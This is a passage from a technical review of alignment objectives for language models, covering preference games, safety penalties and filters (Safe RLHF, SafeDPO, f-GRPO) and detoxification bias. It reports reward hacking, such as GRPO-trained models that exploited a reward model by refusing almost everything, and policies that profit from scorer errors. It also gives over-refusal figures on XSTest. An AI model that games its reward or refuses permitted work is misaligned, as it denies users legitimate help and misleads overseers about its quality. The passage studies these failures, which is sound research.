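If the step sizes shrink suitably, the forward KL from the equilibrium to the policy is at most 8/(τ²(T+1)) after T steps. At τ = 0.1, this bound guarantees a KL of 0.01 only after about 80,000 steps. The theorem also assumes that every response's probability can change freely and that preferences are known exactly.

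For language models, Munos and colleagues use a policy gradient. The current policy generates one response, an opponent generates another, and the preference model's comparison of the two is the reward. They tested different opponents on summarising Reddit posts and used PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, to compare the resulting summaries with those of an RLHF model.

| Opponent during training | Wins against the RLHF model |
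|---|---|
| Current policy | 48.9% |
| Mixture with 12.5% weight on the base model | 59.8% |
| Mixture with 75% weight on the base model | 28.4% |
| Base model | 14.8% |

All of these models beat the base model in at least 94% of comparisons, including the one that did worst against RLHF. Training a policy to beat a weak, fixed opponent therefore didn't prepare it for stronger ones. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment does not show that Nash learning is better than RLHF, because the two methods used different learned models.

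*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) measures a policy's distance from equilibrium by how far its win rate against its strongest opponent falls below 50%. In the cycle without a penalty, a policy that always gives A wins only a third of the time against C, so its distance is 1/6. For a language model, developers would have to train the opponent, and they would underestimate the distance if that opponent were weak.

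### Matching the proportions of preferences

Liu and colleagues prove that, without a penalty and assuming no ties, the equilibrium gives several responses only if no single response wins a majority against every other. A response that does beat all the others is called a Condorcet winner. A policy that always gives the Condorcet winner beats every other policy, so it is the only equilibrium. If there is no Condorcet winner, every response loses to some other response, so a policy that always gives the same response cannot be an equilibrium. In the random-ranking model with three labellers, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of responses.

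Avoiding a single answer is a weak form of diversity, since a 51% majority is enough to remove the other 49% from a two-response game. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, propose a stricter goal, preference matching:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′))

where r is the Bradley–Terry reward. If 51% of people prefer the first of two responses, the policy gives it 51% of the time.

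To find an objective with this optimum, they add an unknown function R(π(y)) to the reward. At the maximum, r + R + π·R′ must be the same for every response. In a matching policy, r equals ln π plus a constant, so R + π·R′ must equal −ln π plus a constant. Solving this gives R(π) = −ln π, apart from terms that don't affect the best policy. The objective is therefore the average reward plus the policy's entropy, with a weight of exactly 1.

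This is the RLHF objective with β = 1 and a uniform distribution in place of the base model. Ordinary RLHF doesn't match preferences because its target also depends on the base model's probabilities. If the base model gives the first of two responses 10% of the time, a 51% preference for that response at β = 1 raises its probability only to 10.4%. If the base model gives each response half the time and β = 0.01, the same preference raises it to 98.2%.

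Removing the base model creates a different problem, because meaningless strings can outweigh good answers by their number. Suppose one good answer competes with 10²⁰ meaningless strings, each with a reward 30 lower. The good answer is about ten trillion times as likely as any single string, but the strings together are still about nine million times as likely as the good answer. When Xiao and colleagues applied the method directly to OPT-1.3B, a small language model from Meta, its text became unreadable, with a perplexity of 2,344 compared with about 7 for ordinary RLHF.

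The method therefore matches preferences only among meaningful responses and heavily penalises all others. It reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model's preferences from 1.16 under ordinary RLHF to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, and from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B. Both models were still some way from a match, and the divergence reflects human preferences only as well as the reward model does.

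### What a choice of payoff can achieve

A game's payoff can also be a function of the preference probability. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, study payoffs of the form Ψ(P(y ≻ y′)), without a KL penalty, and ask which functions Ψ give the equilibrium desirable properties.

One such property is Smith consistency, which a game has if its equilibria give only responses from the Smith set. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group by a majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response. If A, B and C form a cycle and all beat D, the set is A, B and C.

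For functions continuous at 1/2, Shi and colleagues prove that this happens exactly when two conditions hold:

- Ψ(t) + Ψ(1−t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t
- Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2

The first condition makes every policy tie with itself, so an equilibrium policy can't lose to any opponent. Suppose it sometimes gave responses from outside the Smith set. An opponent could copy the policy but leave those responses out. On average, the opponent would tie when the policy's response came from the set and win when it didn't. If the policy gave no responses from the set, any member of the set would beat it. Either way the policy would lose, so it couldn't be an equilibrium.

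The preference model can therefore be wrong about the size of a majority without harming Smith consistency, as long as it correctly identifies which response the majority prefers and its estimates of P(y ≻ y′) and P(y′ ≻ y) sum to 1. Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use don't always meet the second condition. Averaging the estimates from both orders would fix this.

Their other main result is negative. They ask whether some payoff can make a given target π*, which assigns nonzero probability to all n responses, the game's only equilibrium. The payoff for response i against response j may depend only on the ratio of their target probabilities, through a smooth function f, because Bradley–Terry comparisons provide only that ratio. The payoff for identical responses is a constant C, and neither f nor C may depend on n or the target.

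If π* is the only equilibrium, it must earn the same average payoff against every response j:

C·π*(j) + Σ_{i≠j} π*(i) · f( π*(i)/π*(j) ) = constant

This has to hold for every possible target, so it must still hold after a little probability moves from one response to another. Comparing the effect of that move for two different values of j shows that f must have the form f(x) = c/x + d. The left side then becomes

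d + ( C + (n−1)·c − d ) · π*(j)

which is the same for every j only if d = C + (n−1)·c. Since f can't depend on n, c must be zero. But then every payoff equals C and every policy is an equilibrium, so the target isn't the only one. A payoff that depends on n can succeed, but for 40-token texts n is about 10¹⁸⁸.

Shi and colleagues leave games with a KL penalty as an open problem, but one case is simple to solve. If the payoff is the log-odds of the preference, it equals r(y) − r(y′) under the Bradley–Terry model. Adding a KL penalty of weight 1 for diverging from the uniform distribution then makes the equilibrium proportional to exp(r(y)), which matches preferences exactly. The theorem doesn't apply to this penalized game, but the equilibrium is the same target that made OPT-1.3B's text unreadable.

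### When a majority accepts harm

Suppose a prompt has two responses, a direct answer and a refusal, and some people prefer the refusal because they judge the direct answer harmful. The table shows the probability of the direct answer under each target when the two responses are equally likely under the base model.

| People who prefer the direct answer | Equilibrium, no penalty | Equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | Preference matching |
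|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 73.1% | 60% |
| 51% | 100% | 52.5% | 51% |
| 10% | 0% | 1.8% | 10% |
| 1% | 0% | 0.7% | 1% |

In the first row, 40% of people object, but without a penalty their objections don't affect the equilibrium. Changing the payoff wouldn't help unless the game no longer had to satisfy Smith consistency, which requires the majority's response here. Reward maximisation also gives the objectors no weight. Preference matching gives them some, but when 10% of people want the harmful answer, it produces that answer 10% of the time. Xiao and colleagues recommend matching only for questions of opinion or taste, where no single answer is correct.

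None of these targets reflects how serious an objection is. A 60–40 split counts the same in the game whether the minority finds the answer slightly rude or thinks it could get someone killed.

One reply is to keep harm out of the preference vote. Developers could ask people separately whether each response is seriously harmful, set b(y) to zero if more than, say, 20% say yes, and play the game with the filtered model as the base:

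π(y) = a(y) · b(y) · exp( P(y ≻ π)/τ ) / Z

If the 40% who object consider the direct answer seriously harmful, this target assigns it zero probability, however many others prefer it. A softer version subtracts a penalty for harm from the payoff. The developer has to choose the threshold in the first version and the size of the penalty in the second, since neither can be derived from the preference game.

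The game could also account for harm by adding another player. This player could be an adversary that chooses whose preferences count, so that the policy has to satisfy the group it serves worst. If one group always wants the direct answer and another always wants the refusal, the best policy gives each half the time. That protects the minority better than majority rule does, but the policy still gives the harmful direct answer half the time. An adversary that looks for harmful responses would be more useful.

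*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* tests a similar arrangement on mathematics rather than harm. A generator rewrites correct steps of a solution to introduce errors, while a reward model learns to spot them. The generator gets 1 for an error that the reward model misses, 0 for one that it catches and −1 if it fails to introduce an error. The reward model gets 1 for each correct verdict and −1 for each wrong one. These payoffs don't sum to a constant, so, unlike in a preference game, the players' interests are not completely opposed. When the resulting reward model supervised other models' reasoning, average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing reward model.

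In that experiment, a fixed program judged whether each step was wrong by comparing it with a reference solution. A game about harm would also need a judge, usually one without a reference answer. If the judge failed to recognise some kind of harm, the game would give the generator no reward for producing it and would penalise the reward model for flagging it.

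## Can harmlessness be written as a target distribution?

A preference game needs a separate judgement of harm because a majority may prefer a harmful answer. Assume for now that a scorer makes this judgement without mistakes, returning s(x, y) = 1 if the response y to a prompt x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. A developer can combine s with a helpfulness reward r in three main ways.

| Encoding | Target | What the developer sets |
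|---|---|---|
| Filter | a·(1 − s)·exp(r/β) / Z | Nothing beyond r and β |
| Penalty | a·exp((r − C·s)/β) / Z | C, the reward lost for a harmful response |
| Average limit | a·exp((r − λ·s)/β) / Z | τ, the largest acceptable share of harmful responses |

The filter gives harmful responses zero probability. The penalty leaves them possible but, if all rewards are equal, divides their odds by e^(C/β).

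With an average limit, the developer maximises the usual RLHF objective subject to the average of s being at most τ. The standard method subtracts λ·s from the reward and adjusts λ, called a Lagrange multiplier, until the average meets the limit. For any fixed λ, this is ordinary RLHF with the reward r − λ·s, so the target is a tilted distribution of the same form as with a penalty. The difference is that the developer chooses the limit τ on average harm instead of the weight λ.

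As C grows, the penalised target approaches the filter. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, prove this on the assumption that the base model gives harmless responses a total probability of at least δ on every prompt. To keep the target's harmful share below ε, it is enough to set C to

(r_max − r_min) + β·ln((1−δ)/δ) + β·ln((1−ε)/ε)

The first term covers the worst case, in which every harmful response has the highest reward and every harmless one the lowest. If rewards are equal and half of the base model's responses are harmless, reducing the harmful share to one in a million requires C = 13.8β. If only one in a million of the base model's responses is harmless, the required C only doubles, to 27.6β.

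### An average limit is not a limit on each response

Suppose a base model responds harmfully to some prompt 10% of the time, and the developer chooses C to bring this down to 1%. The odds of harm fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the penalty divides them by 11. The table shows the effect of this penalty and a much stronger one on other prompts.

| Base model's harmful share | Odds divided by 11 | C = 10β | Filter | Filter's KL from the base model |
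|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.09% | 0.00005% | 0 | 0.01 |
| 10% | 1% | 0.0005% | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 8.3% | 0.005% | 0 | 0.69 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.45% | 0 | 4.61 |

An average limit has the same weakness, because a single λ applies to all prompts. If a fifth of the prompts have a 50% harm rate and the rest have none, the average is 10%. Limiting the average to 1% still leaves a 5% harm rate for a user who sends only the risky prompts. Bringing every prompt down to 1% would require dividing the odds of harm on the risky ones by 99, whereas the average limit divides them by 19.

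In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) first aimed to maximise helpfulness on the condition that every response the policy can give has a cost c(x, y) of at most zero. They found this hard to enforce with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead.

The cost comes from a model trained on annotators' judgements. They compared pairs of responses for harmfulness and labelled each response safe or unsafe after checking 14 categories of harm. Comparisons alone don't determine where zero falls on the cost scale, so the labels set it, with harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below.

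Averaging these signed costs lets safe responses offset harmful ones. If 80% of responses have a cost of −1 and 20% have a cost of 4, the average is zero, so a policy that is harmful one time in five satisfies the limit. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation" and instead requires the average of max(c, 0) to be zero. That quantity is never negative, so its average is zero only if the policy never gives a harmful response. The condition therefore amounts to the same filter as before, which an ordinary language model can only approximate.

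A graded cost also shifts probability among harmless responses. Suppose a refusal has a cost of −8 and a careful, helpful answer has a cost of −2. At λ = β, the target multiplies the odds of the refusal relative to the helpful answer by e⁶, or about 400, though both are harmless. A yes-or-no score would leave those odds unchanged, but it couldn't penalize severe harms more than mild ones, as a graded cost can.

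During training, Dai and colleagues raise λ when the average cost is above the limit and lower it when the cost is below. They applied the method in three rounds to Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful and 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons of helpfulness, the final model also gained 364 Elo points, which corresponds to beating the original about 89% of the time.

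The adaptive λ did better than seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. Models trained with low weights were less harmless, and those trained with high weights were less helpful. Weights of 1 and 2 improved both qualities, but by less than Safe RLHF did. In theory, however, a fixed weight equal to the final λ defines the same target distribution once the objective includes a KL penalty. The advantage must therefore come from how λ changed during training, or from the experiment having missed a good fixed weight between the ones it tested.

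Later methods replace the limit on average cost with stricter conditions. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two of these methods. HC-RLHF uses a safety guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### Why the target depends on the prompt

The scorer needs the prompt as well as the response, because "Yes, that's a safe dose" may be helpful after one question and lethal after another. A refusal passes a test for harm whatever the prompt, so that test alone can't mark a refusal as wrong, though refusing sometimes is.

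*AlphaAlign* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) labels each prompt as harmful or benign and makes the reward for refusing depend on the label. A refusal earns r_a if the prompt is harmful and −r_a if it is benign. If a base model refuses both kinds of prompt 10% of the time and r_a = 2β, these rewards alone define a target distribution under which the model refuses 45% of harmful prompts and 1.5% of benign ones. A separate reward encourages good answers to benign prompts.

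This requires only one label per prompt, but it equates safety with refusing. The program that awards r_a checks for set phrases such as "Sorry, I can't comply". It therefore gives no safety credit to a reply that steers someone away from a dangerous plan without using such a phrase, and it doesn't penalize a harmful answer to an innocent question.

A developer who already has a well-behaved model can use its distribution as the target and do without a scorer, though the target will be no safer than that model. *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this when a customer's data might undo a model's safety training. It reduces the forward KL from the original model to the model in training on 100 harmful prompts, and removes the part of each update on customer data that works against this goal. When 5% to 25% of the customer's data was harmful, a separate classifier flagged 3.3% to 4.4%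 of the resulting model's responses to harmful prompts, compared with 35% to 54% after ordinary fine-tuning.

### When the base model has no good answer

A filter removes harmful responses but doesn't improve the ones that remain. Suppose that 99.9% of the base model's responses to a prompt are harmful, 0.09% are incoherent and 0.01% clearly explain why the model won't help. If incoherent responses and clear explanations get equal reward, the filtered model is incoherent 90% of the time. Rewarding clear explanations by 4.4β more would reverse those odds, but the developer would first have to find one, which takes about 10,000 samples.

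Kim and colleagues call their assumption about δ mild because a safe refusal is always possible. This ensures that the filtered target exists, but its responses may still be poor or hard to sample. One solution is to fine-tune the base model on well-written refusals before applying the filter, so that some of the responses that pass are good.

### From the penalised target to a loss

Safe RLHF requires a reward model, a cost model and reinforcement learning. In *BSO*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) derive Bregman Safety Optimization, which instead trains directly on labelled pairs. In each pair, people find y_w more helpful than y_l, and the labels s_w and s_l mark whether each response is harmful.

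The derivation starts from the penalised target p. As in DPO, Z cancels in the ratio of two responses' probabilities. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the exponential of the reward difference equals the odds that people prefer one response to the other, so

p(y_w)/p(y_l) = ( a(y_w)/a(y_l) ) · ( P(y_w ≻ y_l)/P(y_l ≻ y_w) )^(1/β) · e^(−C(s_w − s_l)/β)

The three factors are the base model's preference, people's preference for helpfulness and a correction for safety. In the five-response toy case, response 2 is harmless and response 4 is harmful. The base model's probability ratio of response 2 to response 4 is 0.88. If people find response 4 more helpful in 73.1% of comparisons and β = 0.5, the helpfulness factor reduces this ratio to 0.12. A penalty of C = 3 then multiplies it by e⁶, which makes response 2 about 48 times as likely as response 4.

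Nguyen and colleagues rearrange the equation so that people's judgements are on one side and the policy is on the other:

R_data = P(y_l ≻ y_w) / P(y_w ≻ y_l)

R = ( π(y_l)·a(y_w) / (π(y_w)·a(y_l)) )^β · e^(−C(s_w − s_l))

If R = R_data for every pair, the policy equals the penalised target. To measure the mismatch, they use a Bregman divergence. It takes a convex function h, draws the tangent at R and measures how far h lies above that tangent at R_data:

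h(R_data) − h(R) − h′(R)·(R_data − R)

This is zero only when the two ratios are equal. R_data is unknown, but it can be eliminated. In an average over labelled pairs, each ordering counts as often as people prefer it. Multiplying by R_data replaces that frequency with the frequency of the opposite ordering, and reversing a pair turns R into 1/R. Apart from a constant, the average divergence is therefore the average of

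h′(R)·R − h(R) − h′(1/R)

which requires only the policy, the base model and the labels.

Choosing h(R) = (R·ln R − (1+R)·ln(1+R))/2 simplifies this loss to ln(1 + R), or

−ln σ( β·ln(π(y_w)/a(y_w)) − β·ln(π(y_l)/a(y_l)) + C(s_w − s_l) )

This is the DPO loss with an extra safety term. Kim and colleagues had already used the same loss in SafeDPO, where they added the term as a margin to strengthen training. In the derivation, the term comes from the penalty C in the target distribution.

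### Swapping and dropping pairs

A large C makes the factor e^(−C(s_w − s_l)) explode or vanish, which destabilises training. Both methods therefore edit the dataset to imitate a large C:

1. If the preferred response is harmless, keep the pair.
2. If only the preferred response is harmful, swap the two, so that the harmless response wins.
3. If both are harmful, drop the pair.

The edit changes the target. In the original data, people sometimes prefer the harmful response, and how often they do so sets a finite ratio for the policy to match. After the swap, the harmless response is preferred in every mixed pair, so the loss keeps falling as the policy favours it more, whatever the value of C. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't affect the optimum, which is the filter. C now determines how long training keeps pushing mixed pairs apart, rather than how heavily harm is penalised.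 With SafeDPO's settings, β = 0.1 and a margin of 10, the push falls to half strength only after the pair's probability ratio has changed by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁴³.

Dropping pairs also has a drawback. If a model is harmful 90% of the time on a prompt, 81% of independently drawn pairs contain two harmful responses and only 18% are mixed. This leaves the least evidence for training on the prompts where the model is most dangerous. The dropped pairs might also have shown which of two harmful responses was worse, which matters if the trained model still gives harmful responses.

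### Results on PKU-SafeRLHF

Both methods were tested on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 30,000 questions, each with two labelled answers. Kim and colleagues compared SafeDPO with three simpler uses of the same data, all starting from a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model. They scored the outputs with reward and cost models from the Safe RLHF project. Helpfulness is scaled so that the starting model scores 0 and DPO trained on helpfulness preferences scores 10.

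| Training | Harmless responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on helpfulness preferences | 38.6% | 10.0 |
| The same, without pairs whose preferred response is harmful | 50.5% | 9.0 |
| DPO on harmlessness preferences | 76.8% | 1.0 |
| SafeDPO | 97.2% | 4.9 |

Removing the bad examples helped much less than swapping them, because the swap also shows the model which responses to avoid. In a human evaluation on 100 questions, annotators rated 94.3% of SafeDPO's responses safe and 49.9% helpful. Safe RLHF scored almost the same, at 93.2% and 49.7%, while the starting model scored 43% and 86.8%. Many of the questions were requests for something harmful, so part of the drop in helpfulness is intended.

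The XSTest benchmark includes 250 harmless prompts with alarming wording to measure unintended refusals. SafeDPO fully or partly refused 12.4% of them, compared with 3.2% for Safe RLHF. However, SafeDPO gave no harmful answers to the benchmark's unsafe prompts, whereas 15.5% of Safe RLHF's answers were harmful. Kim and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the hard constraint, but the filtered target itself can't explain them, because if all the base model's answers to a harmless question pass the filter, their probabilities don't change. The refusals more likely come from training that generalises from dangerous prompts to harmless ones that look similar.

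Nguyen and colleagues tested Bregman Safety Optimization on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B, both very small by current standards. They compared it with supervised fine-tuning, Safe RLHF, SafeDPO and SACPO, which trains for helpfulness first and then safety. They present the results as charts, without exact numbers.

- **Helpfulness:** Safe RLHF, SACPO and SafeDPO gave up some of the helpfulness of supervised fine-tuning, while the new method preserved it.
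- **Safety:** All the safety methods produced more harmless responses than supervised fine-tuning. At its best setting on Qwen, the new method was slightly ahead of SafeDPO.

The overall advantage was larger on Qwen than on Llama. The Safe RLHF project's reward and cost models were again the judges. For Llama, Nguyen and colleagues also used DeepSeek-V4, a general-purpose language model, as a judge, and it gave the new method the highest scores for both helpfulness and safety.

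It is less clear whether the theory explains the gains. A larger C should bring the penalised target closer to the filter, but on Qwen the results were best at C = 30 and worse at C = 40 and above. The method's default h also gives mixed pairs extra weight, which grows as R^1.2. At the start of training, R is e³⁰ for a mixed pair and 1 for a pair of harmless responses, so the published formula gives the mixed pair about two quadrillion times the weight, and a single mixed pair dominates its batch. Training also caps the size of each update, and this cap probably determines how far the model moves.

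### Preference training as divergence estimation

Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, take a different view of safety training. They argue that common training losses estimate a divergence between two distributions of responses, D⁺ for safe or preferred ones and D⁻ for harmful or rejected ones. In their account, the loss of KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad, estimates total variation. The loss of BCO, which trains the policy as a classifier of such responses, estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and DPO's loss estimates a third divergence specific to that method.

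Training maximises the critic formula from the previous section, E_D⁺[T] − E_D⁻[f*(T)], but here the policy itself supplies the critic, through

T(y) = g( β·ln(π(y)/a(y)) )

where g is an increasing function. D⁺ and D⁻ are fixed by the data, so training doesn't change the divergence between them. It improves the estimate by making the policy a better detector of the difference between safe and harmful responses.

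This also implies a target. The best critic is f′(D⁺(y)/D⁻(y)), and solving for the policy gives

π(y) ∝ a(y) · exp( g⁻¹( f′(D⁺(y)/D⁻(y)) ) / β )

With the recommended choice of g, the formula for forward KL, reverse KL and Jensen–Shannon simplifies to the same distribution:

π(y) ∝ a(y) · ( D⁺(y)/D⁻(y) )^(1/β)

If a response is four times as common among safe examples as among harmful ones, its score is multiplied by 16 at β = 0.5. The formula is an idealisation, because a policy's probabilities must sum to one, so the policy can't represent every possible critic. The ratio is also undefined for responses that appear in neither set, which may include kinds of harm that nobody thought to collect.

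Haldar and colleagues use the theory to explain why safety training separates a model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts. A model that learns to refuse harmful prompts and comply with safe ones must in effect learn to classify prompts. They found that training on pairs of compliant responses and refusals produced stronger separation and better safety than training on ordinary preference data. Models with more separation were also harder to attack, but this correlation doesn't show that the separation protects them.

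### f-GRPO and f-HAL

*f-GRPO & Beyond* (Haldar, Mei et al., 2026) extends the idea to reinforcement learning, where there are no labelled safe and harmful examples. Its method, f-GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt. Responses with above-average rewards stand in for D⁺, and those with below-average rewards stand in for D⁻. Within each set, f-GRPO gives more weight to responses with more extreme rewards and corrects for how likely the policy was to sample each response.

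In the idealised theory, each round of f-GRPO keeps only responses with above-average rewards. When the reward is a yes-or-no test for harm, this produces the filter. If the reward is graded instead, the average rises after every round, so more responses fall below it, until only those with the highest reward remain.

The toy case shows how this can make an assistant always refuse, even when the reward model only slightly prefers refusals. Response 1 is a refusal with a reward of 0.9, responses 2 and 3 are helpful and have rewards of 0.8 and 0.7, and the harmful responses have rewards of zero. The base model's average reward is 0.39, so the first round keeps responses 1, 2 and 3. Their average is 0.78, which eliminates response 3. The average then rises to 0.83, which eliminates response 2 and leaves only the refusal.

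The hybrid method, f-HAL, adds labelled preference data to counteract such errors:

loss = λ · (loss on preference pairs) + (1 − λ) · (f-GRPO loss)

This λ is a mixing weight, not the multiplier in Safe RLHF. Haldar and colleagues prove that the hybrid estimates a divergence between two mixtures, one of high-reward responses and responses labelled safe, the other of low-reward responses and responses labelled harmful.

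They trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on compliance–refusal data, using a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. The total score is the average of robustness (resistance to attacks and detection of toxic text) and performance on three general benchmarks. Below, each figure for a new method is the mean over six divergences.

| Method | Total score, 7B | Total score, 1.5B |
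|---|---|---|
| DPO | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| BCO | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| GRPO | 38.2 | 16.8 |
| f-GRPO (λ = 0) | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| f-HAL (λ = 0.5) | 59.9 | 47.2 |
| Preference pairs only (λ = 1) | 58.3 | 48.4 |

Models trained with GRPO exploited the reward model by refusing almost everything. When asked how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint, the 1.5-billion-parameter GRPO model replied that it couldn't support anything that violates human rights. The f-HAL model answered the question and still refused to generate fake credit card numbers. Frequent refusals didn't make the GRPO models robust, either. An automated attack that adds optimised text to harmful requests succeeded against the 7-billion-parameter version 62% of the time.

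Most of the improvement seems to come from the preference data. Compared with training on preference pairs alone, the hybrid scored 1.6 points higher on the larger model and 1.2 points lower on the smaller one. Haldar and colleagues suggest that larger models can make better use of their own responses.

The choice of divergence mattered more. When the 7-billion-parameter model was trained on preference pairs alone, 56.5% of the attacks in SALAD, a safety benchmark, succeeded against it with forward KL, 54.0% with Jensen–Shannon and 8.8% with reverse KL. According to the formula above, all three should lead to the same policy, so the differences must come from training or from the limits of the idealisation.

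f-GRPO had smaller gains over GRPO on mathematics, where a program can check the answer. For example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 61.7% on a set of 500 problems when trained with f-GRPO using the Pearson divergence, compared with 60.6% with GRPO.

The evidence that f-HAL reduces excessive refusal comes mainly from the pair of example answers and the general benchmarks. On those benchmarks, which test knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, the 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO averaged 21% and the hybrids averaged between 30% and 33%. A direct test would count refusals on harmless prompts that look dangerous, as XSTest does.

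## Do these targets capture harm or only what a scorer detects?

The harmlessness targets in the last section assumed a scorer that makes no mistakes. Real scorers miss some harmful responses and flag some harmless ones, and a target inherits both kinds of error. Suppose 10% of a base model's harmless texts are about a particular group of people. If a filter wrongly rejects 40% of those texts but only 2% of the other harmless ones, it unintentionally reduces the group's share of harmless texts to 6.4%.

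### Lower toxicity scores and their cost

The clearest evidence of this comes from early work on detoxification, which aims to stop models from writing insults, threats and slurs. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, then reduced its toxicity by removing documents from the training data, filtering its outputs and steering its internal activity with PPLM. They scored 25 continuations of each prompt with Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on online comments. The original model produced at least one continuation classified as toxic for 44% of harmless prompts and 87% of toxic ones. Combining all three methods reduced these rates to 1% and 8%.

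Human raters agreed that the text had become less toxic on average. But after strong detoxification, they judged most continuations that still scored high for toxicity to be harmless. In one heavily filtered model, 30.2% of outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

As a model produces less toxic text, false alarms inevitably make up a larger share of what a classifier flags. Suppose a classifier flags 90% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of a model's texts are toxic, 91% of the flagged texts are toxic. If only 0.1% are toxic, 8% of the flagged texts are toxic, and training the model to lower its toxicity score further would mostly remove harmless text.

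The strictest data filter kept 22% of the training documents. The resulting model predicted ordinary web text about as well as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Its predictions got worse for all groups, but most for text by or about marginalised groups. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about female actors.

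*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) found larger gaps with GPT-2 medium. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in white-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority identities. Perplexity on African-American English was about three times as high as on white-aligned English before detoxification, and almost 400 times as high at the strongest setting of another method, GeDi.

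Xu and colleagues trace the problem to the labelled data. Annotators unfamiliar with African-American English often mistake it for toxic language, and many truly toxic comments attack minorities, so classifiers learn to associate both the dialect and the identity words with toxicity. Welbl and colleagues saw a similar error. When their filtered model continued tweets, the classifier flagged at least one continuation as toxic for 22% of tweets in African-American English and 14% of tweets in white-aligned English, but human raters found similar toxicity for the two dialects.

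These models and classifiers are old, so the numbers may not apply to current systems. But the mechanism doesn't depend on model size, so biased labels would mislead a larger model too.

Standard measures of model quality can also change very little despite the damage. Welbl and colleagues prove that if an output filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, the loss on an n-token text rises by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. Suppose a filter accepts each text about female actors with probability 1% and always accepts other texts. The loss on a 100-token text about a female actor then rises by at most 0.046 per token, even though such texts almost disappear from the model's output.

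### How a tilt amplifies errors

If a scorer gives each response a reward equal to its true quality v(y) plus an error e(y), the tilted target is

p(y) = a(y) · exp(v(y)/β) · exp(e(y)/β) / Z

Overrating a response by 0.5 multiplies its weight in the target by 2.7 at β = 0.5 and by 148 at β = 0.1. Lowering β therefore amplifies scoring errors as well as real differences in quality.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether quality still improves depends on how often extreme errors occur. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

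If errors are independent of quality and extreme values are rare enough, the exponentials of quality and error act separately, and the target favours quality just as it would with a perfect scorer. For example, if quality and error both follow normal distributions with variance 1, then at β = 0.5 the average reward rises by 4 and the average quality by 2. Half of the apparent gain is error, but quality keeps improving as β shrinks.

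The result changes if the rewards are heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of an extreme reward falls more slowly than any exponential. The partition function Z is then infinite at every β, so no tilted distribution exists. Kwa and colleagues prove that a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL from the base model. To construct one, they choose a high threshold t and raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, where c is a constant. These responses alone contribute at least c to the average reward.

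The table applies this with c = 10 to a base model whose rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³ and average 1.5.

| Threshold t | Probability of exceeding t, base model | Probability of exceeding t, new policy | Average reward, new policy | KL from base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 16.3 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.002 |

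In the last row, the policy's average reward is 11 times the base model's, but only one response in 10,000 accounts for the increase. If that response's reward comes entirely from error, users get almost the same quality as before. The KL penalty, which is meant to limit this kind of exploitation, is close to zero.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models behave this way, using two open models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts generated by a chat model, the larger model's rewards looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that output the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from the chat model but gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Catastrophic failure therefore seems unlikely for these reward models, although the search covered only a tiny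 fraction of possible texts.

Even if a scorer's errors have light tails, selecting for high rewards may not improve quality when the errors depend on quality. Suppose quality follows a standard normal distribution, and the scorer makes large errors only on mediocre responses (quality between −1 and 1). Nearly all the highest rewards then go to overrated mediocre responses, so selecting for ever higher rewards can't raise average quality above 1. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains earlier experiments in which too much optimisation reduced quality.

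A yes-or-no harm test avoids infinite rewards, but a policy can still exploit the test's mistakes. In the five-response toy case, a policy that repeats one accepted response outscores the leaky policy once β is small enough. If response 3 is harmful but passes the test, the policy could repeat response 3, and all of its output would be harmful.

### A more robust scorer

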